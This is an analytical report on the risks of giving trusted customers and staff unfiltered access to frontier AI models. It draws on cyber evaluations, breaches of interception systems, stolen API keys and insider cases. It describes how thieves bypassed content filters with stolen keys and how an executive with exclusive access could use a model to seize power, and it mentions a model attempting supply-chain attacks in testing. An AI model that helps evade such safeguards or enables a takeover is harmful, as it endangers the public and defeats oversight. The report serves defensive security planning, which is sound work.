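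Every account reaches the same model, so a thief who steals one password gains the full capability, and stealing a second mostly adds speed. This is a version of the cryptographers' "concentrated target", but an escrow agency has one store of keys to protect, while a developer has to rely on every approved customer to keep its credentials safe.

In practice the accounts would not be independent, since a flaw in a shared login system could expose many of them together. In the extreme case, thieves get either all 1,000 accounts or none, and the yearly chance of a compromise is only 0.5%. The expected number of accounts compromised per year, n × p, is five whether or not the accounts are independent.

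The chance of a compromise says nothing about how much damage follows. A rough estimate of the expected harm multiplies three things: the expected number of compromised accounts, the hours until the developer revokes each one, and the harm a thief can do per hour. The first two give the expected hours of stolen access in a year:

| Accounts | Chance of at least one compromise | Expected compromises | Time to revocation | Expected hours of stolen access |
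|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 0.25 | One week | 42 |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 5 | One hour | 5 |

The larger programme is almost certain to suffer a theft, but thieves would have about an eighth as much time. A developer can therefore offset some of the risk of admitting more defenders by detecting theft faster, but not all of it, because a thief keeps any exploit the model has already written.

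The harm possible per hour depends on the model and has been rising. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results approximate what a thief could do with an unfiltered endpoint. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

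A developer that revoked a stolen credential after 24 hours would have interrupted at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs. With GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, at least half of the successful runs would have finished by then. A $168 bill would also hardly stand out in a security team's account. Since a thief could run several attacks at once, a cap on simultaneous use would also reduce the harm.

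Real networks may take longer to break into than the simulated one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the simulation and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, a revocation process that takes days looks too slow for the newest models.

### What the endpoint adds to what attackers already have

An attacker who cannot steal a credential can download an open-weight model instead. An endpoint should therefore be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what attackers could do anyway. Kapoor and colleagues used the term for the opposite comparison, asking how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. They reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most had not clearly measured marginal risk.

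A stolen escrow key exposes private messages that a thief usually cannot get elsewhere. Whether stolen access to an unfiltered endpoint is equally hard to replace depends on how far the closed model is ahead of openly available ones.

The most direct evidence is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026, updated August). It compares Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with American closed models whose system-level safeguards the two institutes had arranged to have disabled. This is close to comparing an open-weight model with an unfiltered endpoint.

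One test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had used. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

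The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models in earlier tests had managed six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent any of this work, so an attacker would not have needed a jailbreak.

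The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. The test network also had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so success there does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company. The comparison between models still suggests that in July an unfiltered American endpoint would have given attackers much more capability than the models they could download. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed reports.

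Closed models have advanced since then. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in September. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 made progress on the test suite in which GPT-6 Astra wrote its browser exploit, but produced no verified solutions.

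Closed models have a fairly short lead over open-weight ones in cybersecurity. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise matched that model's hacking ability to a closed model released four months earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's more recent analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reached its estimate by comparing the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models.

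Models can change a lot in six months, though. AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April. If they do, an endpoint that adds considerable risk today may add little next summer, although closed models will presumably have improved by then as well.

An attacker has little reason to steal access to an unfiltered endpoint for work that open-weight models already do well. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. A developer could therefore relax the filters on an older model that open-weight models have caught up with. Incident responders who only need to read a log would lose little by using the older model, since GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging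 Face, but red teams that need the strongest model would lose more.

All these comparisons concern hacking. They don't measure how much a helpful-only model would help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and AISI states that its results do not extend to other capabilities. A developer therefore cannot use cybersecurity figures to justify removing safeguards on every subject.

Marginal risk also faces a more general objection. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if each new model is compared only with existing ones, total risk could grow exponentially while each increase looks small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) usually favours measuring the added risk for dangers such as cyberattacks, but notes that it is unsettled whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If the baseline includes models that competitors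 are expected to release, a company could justify releasing a dangerous model by predicting that its competitors will do the same.

This objection is stronger against releasing weights than against opening an endpoint, because a developer can close an endpoint if the baseline turns out to be wrong. But a developer should still estimate the total harm its endpoint could do, because the existence of GLM-5.3 does not make a stolen copy of its capabilities harmless.

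### Which parts of the encryption argument carry over

The argument about concentrated targets applies well to unfiltered endpoints. Thieves have good reason to seek a credential that unlocks a much stronger model than they can download, and each additional customer gives them another place to steal one. The arguments about complexity and jurisdiction also apply.

An endpoint does not require anyone to keep a key to past conversations, so the argument from forward secrecy mostly fails. A developer can also relax the filters on one account and leave them in place on the rest, so the objection that access for a few weakens security for every user mostly fails too.

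This supports limiting exceptions, but not refusing them all. If a monitor returns only a score and runs on a model no better than GLM-5.3, someone who steals its credential gains almost nothing, even if the credential never expires. Giving a thousand outside companies helpful-only access to the strongest model would be much riskier. If each company had a 0.5% chance of theft per year, the developer should expect five thefts a year. Even one could let the thief obtain exploits or instructions for a weapon, and revoking the credential afterward would not recover them.

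## Whether attackers go after privileged channels

The estimate of five thefts a year rests on an invented 0.5% risk per account, because unfiltered endpoints are too new for anyone to have measured the real rate. Telephone networks have a longer record of attacks on privileged channels. Many contain a lawful-interception system, which lets the authorities tap chosen lines, and intruders have used such systems to spy on the governments they serve.

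### The Athens affair

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed hidden software in three telephone exchanges belonging to Vodafone Greece, and they added a fourth in October. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. The software used the exchanges' own tapping function to copy live calls to mobile phones the intruders controlled. The targets were about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

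An Ericsson exchange of this type normally has two parts for tapping. One carries out the taps, and the other is a management program in which staff enter each authorised request. Each part keeps a list of taps, so an auditor can compare the two and find any tap that nobody ordered. Vodafone had not bought the management program, but a software upgrade in early 2003 had installed the part that carries out taps. The company therefore had a working tapping function that it did not use, and no list of authorised taps to check it against. The intruders also hid their own list and kept their commands out of the exchange's logs.

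The intruders accidentally exposed themselves on 24 January 2005, when they updated their software and the new version stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate the failures, and Ericsson reported the hidden programs on 4 March. Within days Vodafone had disabled and removed the programs, which almost certainly warned the intruders and ended investigators' chance to locate the phones that were receiving the calls.

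Routine housekeeping destroyed other evidence. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days because they also needed the space for billing data. An upgrade wiped the access records on two servers, and Vodafone destroyed the visitors' books when their six-month retention period ran out. A Greek regulator later fined the company €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007, nobody knew who the intruders were, whether someone inside Vodafone had helped them, or how many calls they had heard. Investigators never found any recordings.

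In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis describes how two of the cryptographers behind the 1997 report on key recovery reacted to the break-in. Blaze took it as evidence that interception functions attract attackers. Steven Bellovin agreed, but also stressed logging and procedure. Bellovin's addition seems more useful. The built-in function saved the intruders a good deal of work, but since they could secretly rewrite the exchange's software, they might have found another way to copy calls. Better records could have exposed them months earlier.

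Vodafone also had no use for the function at the time. A developer runs a similar risk, for no benefit, if it switches off a classifier for a test and forgets to switch it back on, or leaves a helpful-only model accessible after testing ends.

### Salt Typhoon and the FBI's own system

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that US investigators link to the Chinese state. In a joint statement, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said Chinese hackers had stolen customers' call records from several telecommunications companies and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some of the information that US authorities had requested under court orders.

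At least nine American carriers lost control of parts of their networks to hackers over about two years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The hackers had reached the systems that handle wiretap requests. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reports that most of the people whose records they collected were probably in the Washington area, and that in a few cases they tried to read someone's text messages and listen to their calls. Officials would not say how many carriers or people the campaign had affected. An FBI official said the bureau had been investigating since late spring and early summer 2024, but the joint statement does not explain what first alerted anyone.

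Salt Typhoon shows that capable attackers will take what a privileged system holds once they are inside a network. It is weaker evidence that the system drew them there, although the campaign is often cited as proof that access built for the police will let in spies. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports that, according to the same FBI official, the wiretap systems were only one of several targets. A carrier's call records would attract a foreign intelligence service even if the carrier had no interception system.

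A later breach is a clearer example because it hit a surveillance system run by the FBI itself. The bureau began investigating unusual activity there on 17 February 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that the system stored records of whom the bureau's targets had communicated with, but not what they had said. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) adds that it held personal identification data. The FBI confirmed that the intruders got in through a third party, which CPO Magazine describes as a commercial internet service vendor. Press reports pointed to China, but Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed a link, and any connection with Salt Typhoon was unclear.

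The intruders could benefit from this breach without listening to any calls. A spy agency that learns which numbers the FBI is monitoring can tell which of its agents to warn or withdraw. A developer that runs a trusted-access programme holds a similar list of which organisations use its models with relaxed safeguards, which systems they are testing and, in some cases, which flaws they have found but not yet repaired. If the developer keeps those records to catch misuse, it has to protect them about as carefully as the endpoint.

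### The Mythos Preview access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at hacking for general release, to a limited number of companies. A handful of people in a private online group began using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which first reported the access two weeks later. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

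The group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, but they still had to find the new model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that they guessed its location with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The Mercor breach did not by itself let the group use the model, and the contractor's access was apparently not enough either. Anyone assessing the damage at Mercor would have had trouble foreseeing this use of the stolen information.

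The group belonged to an online community that looks for unreleased models. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, reports that members described their purpose as exploration and said they had used Mythos regularly but not for hacking. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, adds that they avoided hacking partly to avoid detection, and that they claimed to have access to other unreleased models. Nobody outside the group has publicly confirmed either claim. If the first is true, fear of monitoring restrained them, although the monitoring apparently did not reveal that their access was unauthorised.

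Anthropic confirmed much less, saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Jungco's (2026) *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* notes that Anthropic did not publicly identify the vendor.

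*Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a 28 April bulletin from California's Cybersecurity Integration Center (CAL-CSIC), is the closest thing to a published outcome. It cites press reports that three people had gained access, and Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control. The bulletin does not cover what the three people asked the model to do or when Anthropic cut them off. Anthropic does not appear to have published a fuller account.

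The group used a hosted service and, as far as anyone has reported, never had a copy of the weights, although some headlines called the incident a leak of the model. Anthropic could therefore end the access, but if Bloomberg's dates are right, the group had it for at least two weeks, far longer than the newest models need to break into AISI's simulated network. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests but doesn't prove that journalists noticed the intruders before the company did.

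David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had Mythos, and he thought thousands of their employees could probably use it. His reasoning matches the formula for the chance of at least one theft. But the group is not known to have gained access through any of those companies. An estimate based on approved customers would have left out the contractor, who had access through work for Anthropic.

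Lindner also believed that China must already have the model if an online forum could get it, but no public evidence supports this guess. It is also unclear from the reports which safeguards were running on the version the group reached. The case is therefore good evidence that people will try to get a restricted model on its first day, but weaker evidence about what they would do with an unfiltered one.

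### The trade in stolen model access

Most thieves of AI access have more ordinary aims. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), from its lawsuit in a federal court in Virginia, gives the fullest description of one such operation, by a group the company calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that in late July 2024 it found someone using its customers' API keys to produce prohibited images. An investigation concluded that the group had stolen keys from several customers. The group had built a simple program that let users request images without writing code, and a relay that forwarded each request to Microsoft's service using a stolen key. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

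Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into people who created the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, often at several prices, and people who used them. The company named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. After a court order let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on, members began to blame one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. One email claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users, but the sender was trying to shift blame, so the claim is not very reliable.

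Microsoft does not know how the group obtained all the keys. Its public announcement describes the group collecting credentials from public sources where customers had left them exposed. Programmers sometimes expose a key by publishing code that contains it. Anthropic's current rules on short-lived credentials for vetted users would help here, because a key found in old code would usually have expired.

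These thieves still had to get past Microsoft's content filters. They designed their software to stop the service from rewriting prompts and to report which prompts it had rejected, which helped them learn how to evade the filters. Microsoft gives full control of its content filters only to trusted customers it has approved. Customers can also apply to have abuse monitoring switched off. If Microsoft agrees, it stores none of their prompts or answers, which it otherwise keeps for up to 30 days. A thief with the key of a customer who had both exemptions would face fewer filters and leave Microsoft much less evidence.

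Nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that Storm-2139 ever got such a key. But the group stole keys from several companies and built tools to bypass the filters, so it would presumably have valued one. Three of the defendants did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, and may only have wanted free access to a model.

By 2026 security companies called this kind of theft LLMjacking, and criminals were running it as a business. Wiz (2026), a cloud security company, describes a campaign between December 2025 and January 2026 in which attackers searched the internet for AI servers that required no login or were misconfigured. They checked that the access worked and then resold it through a marketplace.

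The attackers also targeted models that organisations hosted themselves. This complicates the advice that a security team should run an open-weight model instead of asking a developer for an exception, because a team that sets one up in a hurry during a break-in could easily leave it open to the same searches.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* that hackers had used a leaked administrator key to subscribe a victim's Amazon cloud account to AI models and run up charges. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026), published the following month, describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The stolen credentials could open further accounts, so one poorly protected model can lead to other thefts.

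Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that attacks that hijack access to language models have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that buyers on underground markets seek credentials for these models. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that in some cases the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region.

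A bill of that size gets attention, so thieves who resell access are probably easier to find than thieves who spend only a little to get one good exploit. A developer that watches only for unusual spending would miss the thieves looking for an exploit, who are more dangerous.

### Stolen attack tools

Security organisations have also lost the hacking tools themselves. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish tools that researchers traced to the NSA. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread worldwide, locking files and disrupting hospitals in England. Another destructive program, NotPetya, used it in June. There is still no settled public explanation of how the Shadow Brokers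 got the tools.

FireEye, an American security company, suffered a milder theft. In December 2020 it disclosed that state-backed intruders had stolen the tools its red teams used to test customers' defences. None of the tools exploited a flaw unknown to the maker of the affected software. FireEye published hundreds of countermeasures to help other companies detect or block the tools, and said it had seen no sign of anyone using the stolen tools. The intruders had got in through a tampered update to network-management software made by SolarWinds.

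Neither the NSA nor FireEye could take back the tools stolen from it. A developer can close a stolen account, but the thief keeps any exploits the model has already written. If the model found flaws that nobody else knew about, a week of access might leave the thief with a collection closer to the NSA's than to FireEye's.

FireEye knew what the intruders had taken, so it could tell others what to look for. After a similar theft, a developer with complete logs could publish ways to detect the exploits. If the account had zero data retention, the developer might know only that someone had used the model, and could not tell anyone which flaws to repair.

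### What the cases say about the odds

These cases are not enough to estimate p, because that would require knowing how many privileged channels exist and how many have never been compromised. A list of famous failures also makes such channels look more dangerous than they are, because a lawful-interception system that works properly for 20 years does not make the news, and neither does a security team that uses relaxed safeguards to repair its software and then closes the account.

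Undetected thefts bias the record in the other direction. The Athens intruders might have listened for years if their own update had not interfered with text messages. The public learned about the Mythos group because someone spoke to a reporter, which a foreign intelligence service would try to avoid. Nobody can tell from public information which bias is larger, so I would be cautious about any estimate that treats the reported cases as a fair sample.

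The cases are more informative about motive. Curious amateurs sought access to Mythos on the day it was announced, criminals have built a trade in ordinary model access, and states have repeatedly broken into surveillance systems. No one in the AI cases is known to have stolen a developer's relaxed access and used it for a serious attack. But an endpoint that does more would probably attract at least as much interest, so a developer opening one for its strongest model should assume that people will try to get in.

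Suppliers deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. The intruders at FireEye and in the FBI's system both came in through another company, and the Mythos group needed a contractor as well as information from Mercor. Strict conditions on the customers of a trusted-access programme don't address the risk from the developer's own vendors unless the same conditions apply to them. Underhill recommends that companies make the addresses of unreleased systems hard to guess. That would have slowed the Mythos group, but it would be safer for the server to check on every request whether the account may use the model.

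That check would stop a contractor whose job did not involve the restricted model, but it would not stop a contractor whose job did, or an employee of an approved customer who shared access with friends.

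## Whether trusted people misuse privileged access

A server that checks every request still admits anyone entitled to use it. Insider risk is the risk that such a person misuses their access or gives it to others. In the Mythos case, a contractor with a legitimate login of some kind let in friends who had none. Surveillance agencies, companies with large customer databases and makers of hacking tools have also had insider cases.

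### Curiosity, foreign states and bribes

In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA's inspector general (2013) listed 12 proven cases of deliberate misuse of the agency's surveillance systems since the start of 2003. Most concerned a partner or former partner. From about 1998 to 2003, one employee collected and listened to calls on nine phone numbers belonging to foreign women. He was caught after a woman he was sleeping with suspected it and told another government employee. On his first day with the system, a serviceman looked up six of a former girlfriend's email addresses and later said he had done it to practise. An audit found the searches four days after he made them.

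Polygraph (lie detector) tests revealed two of the agency's cases. In a third, an employee due for a polygraph retest in 2011 admitted beforehand to a search he had made in 2004. Seven of the 12 people retired or resigned before they were disciplined.

This motive applies less directly to a model endpoint, because a language model has no file on an analyst's girlfriend. But an analyst could get much the same information by using a model that will break into accounts. In the 2004 case, the NSA's system automatically blocked the employee's search on his own home number because it belonged to an American. Safeguards restrain insiders as well as outsiders, and an unfiltered endpoint has fewer of them.

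Other insiders have worked for a foreign state. Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East. An appeals court opinion in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) recounts that in December 2014 he met a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. The adviser gave him a luxury watch, and they discussed an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Over the next few months, Abouammo repeatedly used an internal tool that displayed the account's private details, including its email address and phone number. The adviser wired $300,000 in three payments, two of them after Abouammo left the company. Investigators never recovered the messages between the two men, so the evidence that he passed on the details was circumstantial.

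The court's account mentions no security vetting for the job. Abouammo was also expected to handle complaints about impostor accounts, so looking up a stranger's details would not have seemed odd in itself. The FBI questioned him in October 2018, more than three and a half years after those searches. A jury convicted him in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to 42 months. The appeal court later threw out the sentence but upheld the convictions. In June 2026, the Supreme Court overturned only his conviction for faking an invoice, because prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong state, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. He had left prison a year earlier.

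The bribes in the Coinbase case went to people with more junior jobs. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report that criminals paid overseas customer support agents to copy customers' records from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, at a cost to the company of up to $400 million. LexisNexis cites a filing with Maine's attorney general that puts the number of people affected at 69,461, and dates the breach to December 2024 and its discovery to May 2025. However, the security company Bitdefender reports that Coinbase's security teams noticed suspicious activity in January, so the company probably knew something was wrong well before it knew how much the agents had taken. In May the criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions.

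The Week (2025) reports that Indian police arrested a former support agent that December, but there appears to be no public report that any of the bribed agents has been convicted. Coinbase and TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that had worked for it, also disagree about who took part. TaskUs told Fortune (2025) that it had found only two employees who stole data, and alleged, without giving details, that some Coinbase staff were involved.

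A trusted-access programme could have the same weakness. A developer may vet a hospital group carefully without learning much about the contractor who watches its alerts at night. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of users in its lowest tier, Defense Access, so a criminal might have many people to try to bribe.

### Security professionals

People who respond to break-ins are among those that programme operators most want to admit. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims for DigitalMint. They and another negotiator, Angelo Martino, began carrying out ransomware attacks themselves.

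The three used software from BlackCat, a criminal group that supplied ransomware to others. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, they agreed to give BlackCat's administrators 20% of any ransom. Security Affairs' *Two US cybersecurity experts sentenced in ransomware case, third awaits July ruling* lists five American companies they attacked in 2023, with known demands ranging from $300,000 to about $10 million. Only one, a medical device company, paid a ransom, which was about $1.27 million. The attack on a doctor's office led to a leak of patients' data.

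Martino also betrayed his employer's clients. The US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* reports that BlackCat began paying him in April 2023 for the confidential negotiating positions of five victims, which helped the gang get the largest possible ransoms. In July 2026, a court sentenced him to 70 months in prison. Goldberg and Martin had each received four years that spring.

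The Justice Department did not explain in its announcements how investigators found the men or what vetting they had passed. The attacks ended in late 2023, and Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty two years later. Martin joined Martino's company after the conspiracy had begun, so a check for past convictions could hardly have uncovered it. DigitalMint denied misconduct, dismissed the two employees and cooperated with the authorities.

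Only Martino's leaks were strictly a misuse of privileged access. The ransomware came from criminals, and the Justice Department does not allege that the men attacked their employers' clients. But the attacks do show that people whose jobs suit them for a trusted-access programme can also be extortionists. In 2026, men with those jobs might have had little trouble joining their employers' approved accounts.

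The exploit components that Peter Williams stole are closer to what an unfiltered endpoint can produce. Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a cybersecurity unit of the American defence company L3Harris. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that over three years he stole eight components meant only for the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. According to CyberScoop, details read out in court pointed to a company called Operation Zero. Williams signed contracts with the broker, some of which paid him for continuing support. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and received a sentence of a little over seven years the following February. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

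The Justice Department did not say in its announcement how Williams was caught. Uren (2025) reports that Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 until the mid-2010s. The agency presumably vetted him thoroughly, and a developer reading an application from him would probably have counted the job in his favour.

Trenchant had a known stock of exploits, so it could work out what was missing. An approved user of an unfiltered endpoint could ask the model for an exploit that the user's employer never knew existed. Because nothing would be missing from the employer's stock, it might learn of the exploit only if the developer had kept a record of the request.

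### Why there is no misuse rate

Knowing what share of trusted people misuse their access each year would be useful, but that share is hard to calculate. The number of people with privileged access is seldom public, and counts of those who misused it leave out everyone who was never caught.

The NSA's letter lists 12 cases in about 10.7 years but doesn't state how many people had access to the systems. If 10,000 people had access throughout and the agency found every case, the rate would be about one person in 8,900 per year. If only 1,000 people had access and the agency found one case in ten, it would be about one in 89. A team of 75, the most that Anthropic normally approves for its Red Team tier, would have a 0.8% chance of at least one misuser in a given year at the lower rate and a 57% chance at the higher rate. These assumptions are all invented, but both sets are consistent with the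 letter.

People also disagree about what to count as misuse. The national security blog emptywheel's *Half the LOVEINT Violations Committed by Non-NSA Employees* (2013) called the list "pretty meaningless", because the NSA's internal reports classed about 9% of all violations as breaches of rules the analyst knew. The blog treats these as wilful. Some may have been, but an analyst can also skip a known procedure out of haste, which is very different from spying on a spouse. A developer would have the same problem deciding whether an approved tester who strayed outside a client's network had misused the model or made a mistake.

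The rate of misuse for one kind of access may not apply to another. Someone selling a customer list has to find a buyer, while someone selling a working exploit may be offered millions. Prosecutors said Williams had sold his for up to $4 million.

### Developers' own staff

The people with the least restricted access to a model usually work for its developer. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that this access could eventually help a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Their argument concerns models that surpass the best human experts at hacking, weapons development and political strategy. They considered such models far more capable than those available at the time.

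They argue that as models become more dangerous, developers will let fewer employees use them without safeguards. In 2025, many employees could use helpful-only models, and the public got a restricted version some months later. Chief executives may escape the new limits, because they can demand unmonitored access by citing productivity or the need to reduce legal liability. Senior officials can make similar demands by citing national security. If AI systems also take over AI research, fewer human researchers will need the strongest models, and fewer people will be able to notice what the leaders do with them.

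The danger in this argument comes from exclusive access. If thousands of people have a capability and one misuses it, others can respond with the same tool. A chief executive with the only copy of a much stronger model might use it to hack military systems or plan a takeover, and nobody else would have anything comparable. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader might consider a coup only after a helpful-only model's output identified it as the best way to achieve the leader's aims. They do not say how many leaders would be tempted.

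One objection is that nobody has had exclusive access for long. Several companies build models of similar strength, and open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by several months in hacking. Davidson and colleagues reply that a few months could matter far more once AI does the research. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. That estimate is speculative. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, but it does require one project to pull well ahead and stay there, and so far none has done so in public.

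The argument also conflicts with the usual security advice. A developer worried about theft wants as few people as possible to hold unfiltered access, but if only three executives hold it, nobody outside that group can match or check them. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose different access for different capabilities. They would share help with strategy and general intellectual work widely, with the public if that is safe and otherwise with many employees, auditors and parts of government. They would want a powerful hacking capability to be used to strengthen the defences of AI companies, governments and essential infrastructure before it becomes widely available, with several people closely monitoring its use.

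One suggestion is to allow access to models without safeguards ("helpful-only" models) only through an interface that records and monitors use, or to require more than one person's permission. A developer could go further and, instead of training a general helpful-only model, adapt a model for each test that needs one and perhaps delete it afterwards. This suits evaluators fairly well, since they need a model without safeguards only for a limited time. But technical staff often fine-tune models as part of their research and could remove the safeguards that way, so any limit on helpful-only models has to cover fine-tuning too.

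### Two-person approval and separation of duties

Two-person approval means that nobody can use a privilege alone. At an AI developer, one employee might ask to turn off a classifier for an account, and the server would make the change only after someone on another team approved it. Separation of duties divides a process so that no one person controls all of it. For example, the team that grants access could not alter the records of how people use it.

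Both measures should work best against people acting alone. If one employee in 100 would approve an improper request and the system picks the approver at random, the second approval stops 99 in 100 such requests on average. That rate doesn't hold if the first person can choose or recruit the second.

The insider cases provide some indirect evidence on whether requiring a second approval would prevent misuse. The NSA's letter describes each of its 12 cases as the work of one person, and most of them would have struggled to justify a target such as a girlfriend's phone number to a colleague. A second approval would probably have stopped many of those searches. But other cases involved more than one insider. Abouammo told the FBI that he had introduced a second Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, to his Saudi contact. Alzabarah repeatedly opened the same critic's account and fled to Saudi Arabia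 after Twitter questioned him. The BlackCat conspiracy involved three professionals from two companies, and in the Coinbase case, criminals bribed a group of agents. A rule that let any two colleagues approve each other's requests might have done little in those cases.

None of this evidence measures how much misuse the two precautions prevent. Davidson and colleagues recommend them without giving a success rate, and acknowledge that two people could conspire to get harmful code through a review. The Clipper chip split each key between two agencies, but too few people used it to test the arrangement seriously. The Athens affair gives no better evidence, because Vodafone had never bought the program that kept a separate list of authorised taps.

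The precautions also have to suit the work. An AI agent investigating a break-in may send thousands of requests, and a person asked to approve each one would soon stop reading them. It makes more sense for the second person to approve the target, the time period and the safeguards to be lifted, and for the server to enforce those terms. An incident response team would need an approver on call at night. For a monitor that runs all day, two people could approve changes to what it may read and return, rather than each request.

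Approval by a subordinate works least well against the executives Davidson and colleagues worry about, because an employee may be afraid to refuse the person who sets their pay. Davidson and colleagues want security measures that hold against even the most senior insiders, but concede that a powerful leader could remove many of them. A developer could make such measures harder to remove by having someone outside the company, whom the chief executive cannot dismiss, give one of the two approvals for its least restricted models. The outsider would need enough technical knowledge to judge a request and the power to refuse it.

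## Whether the model itself becomes the hazard

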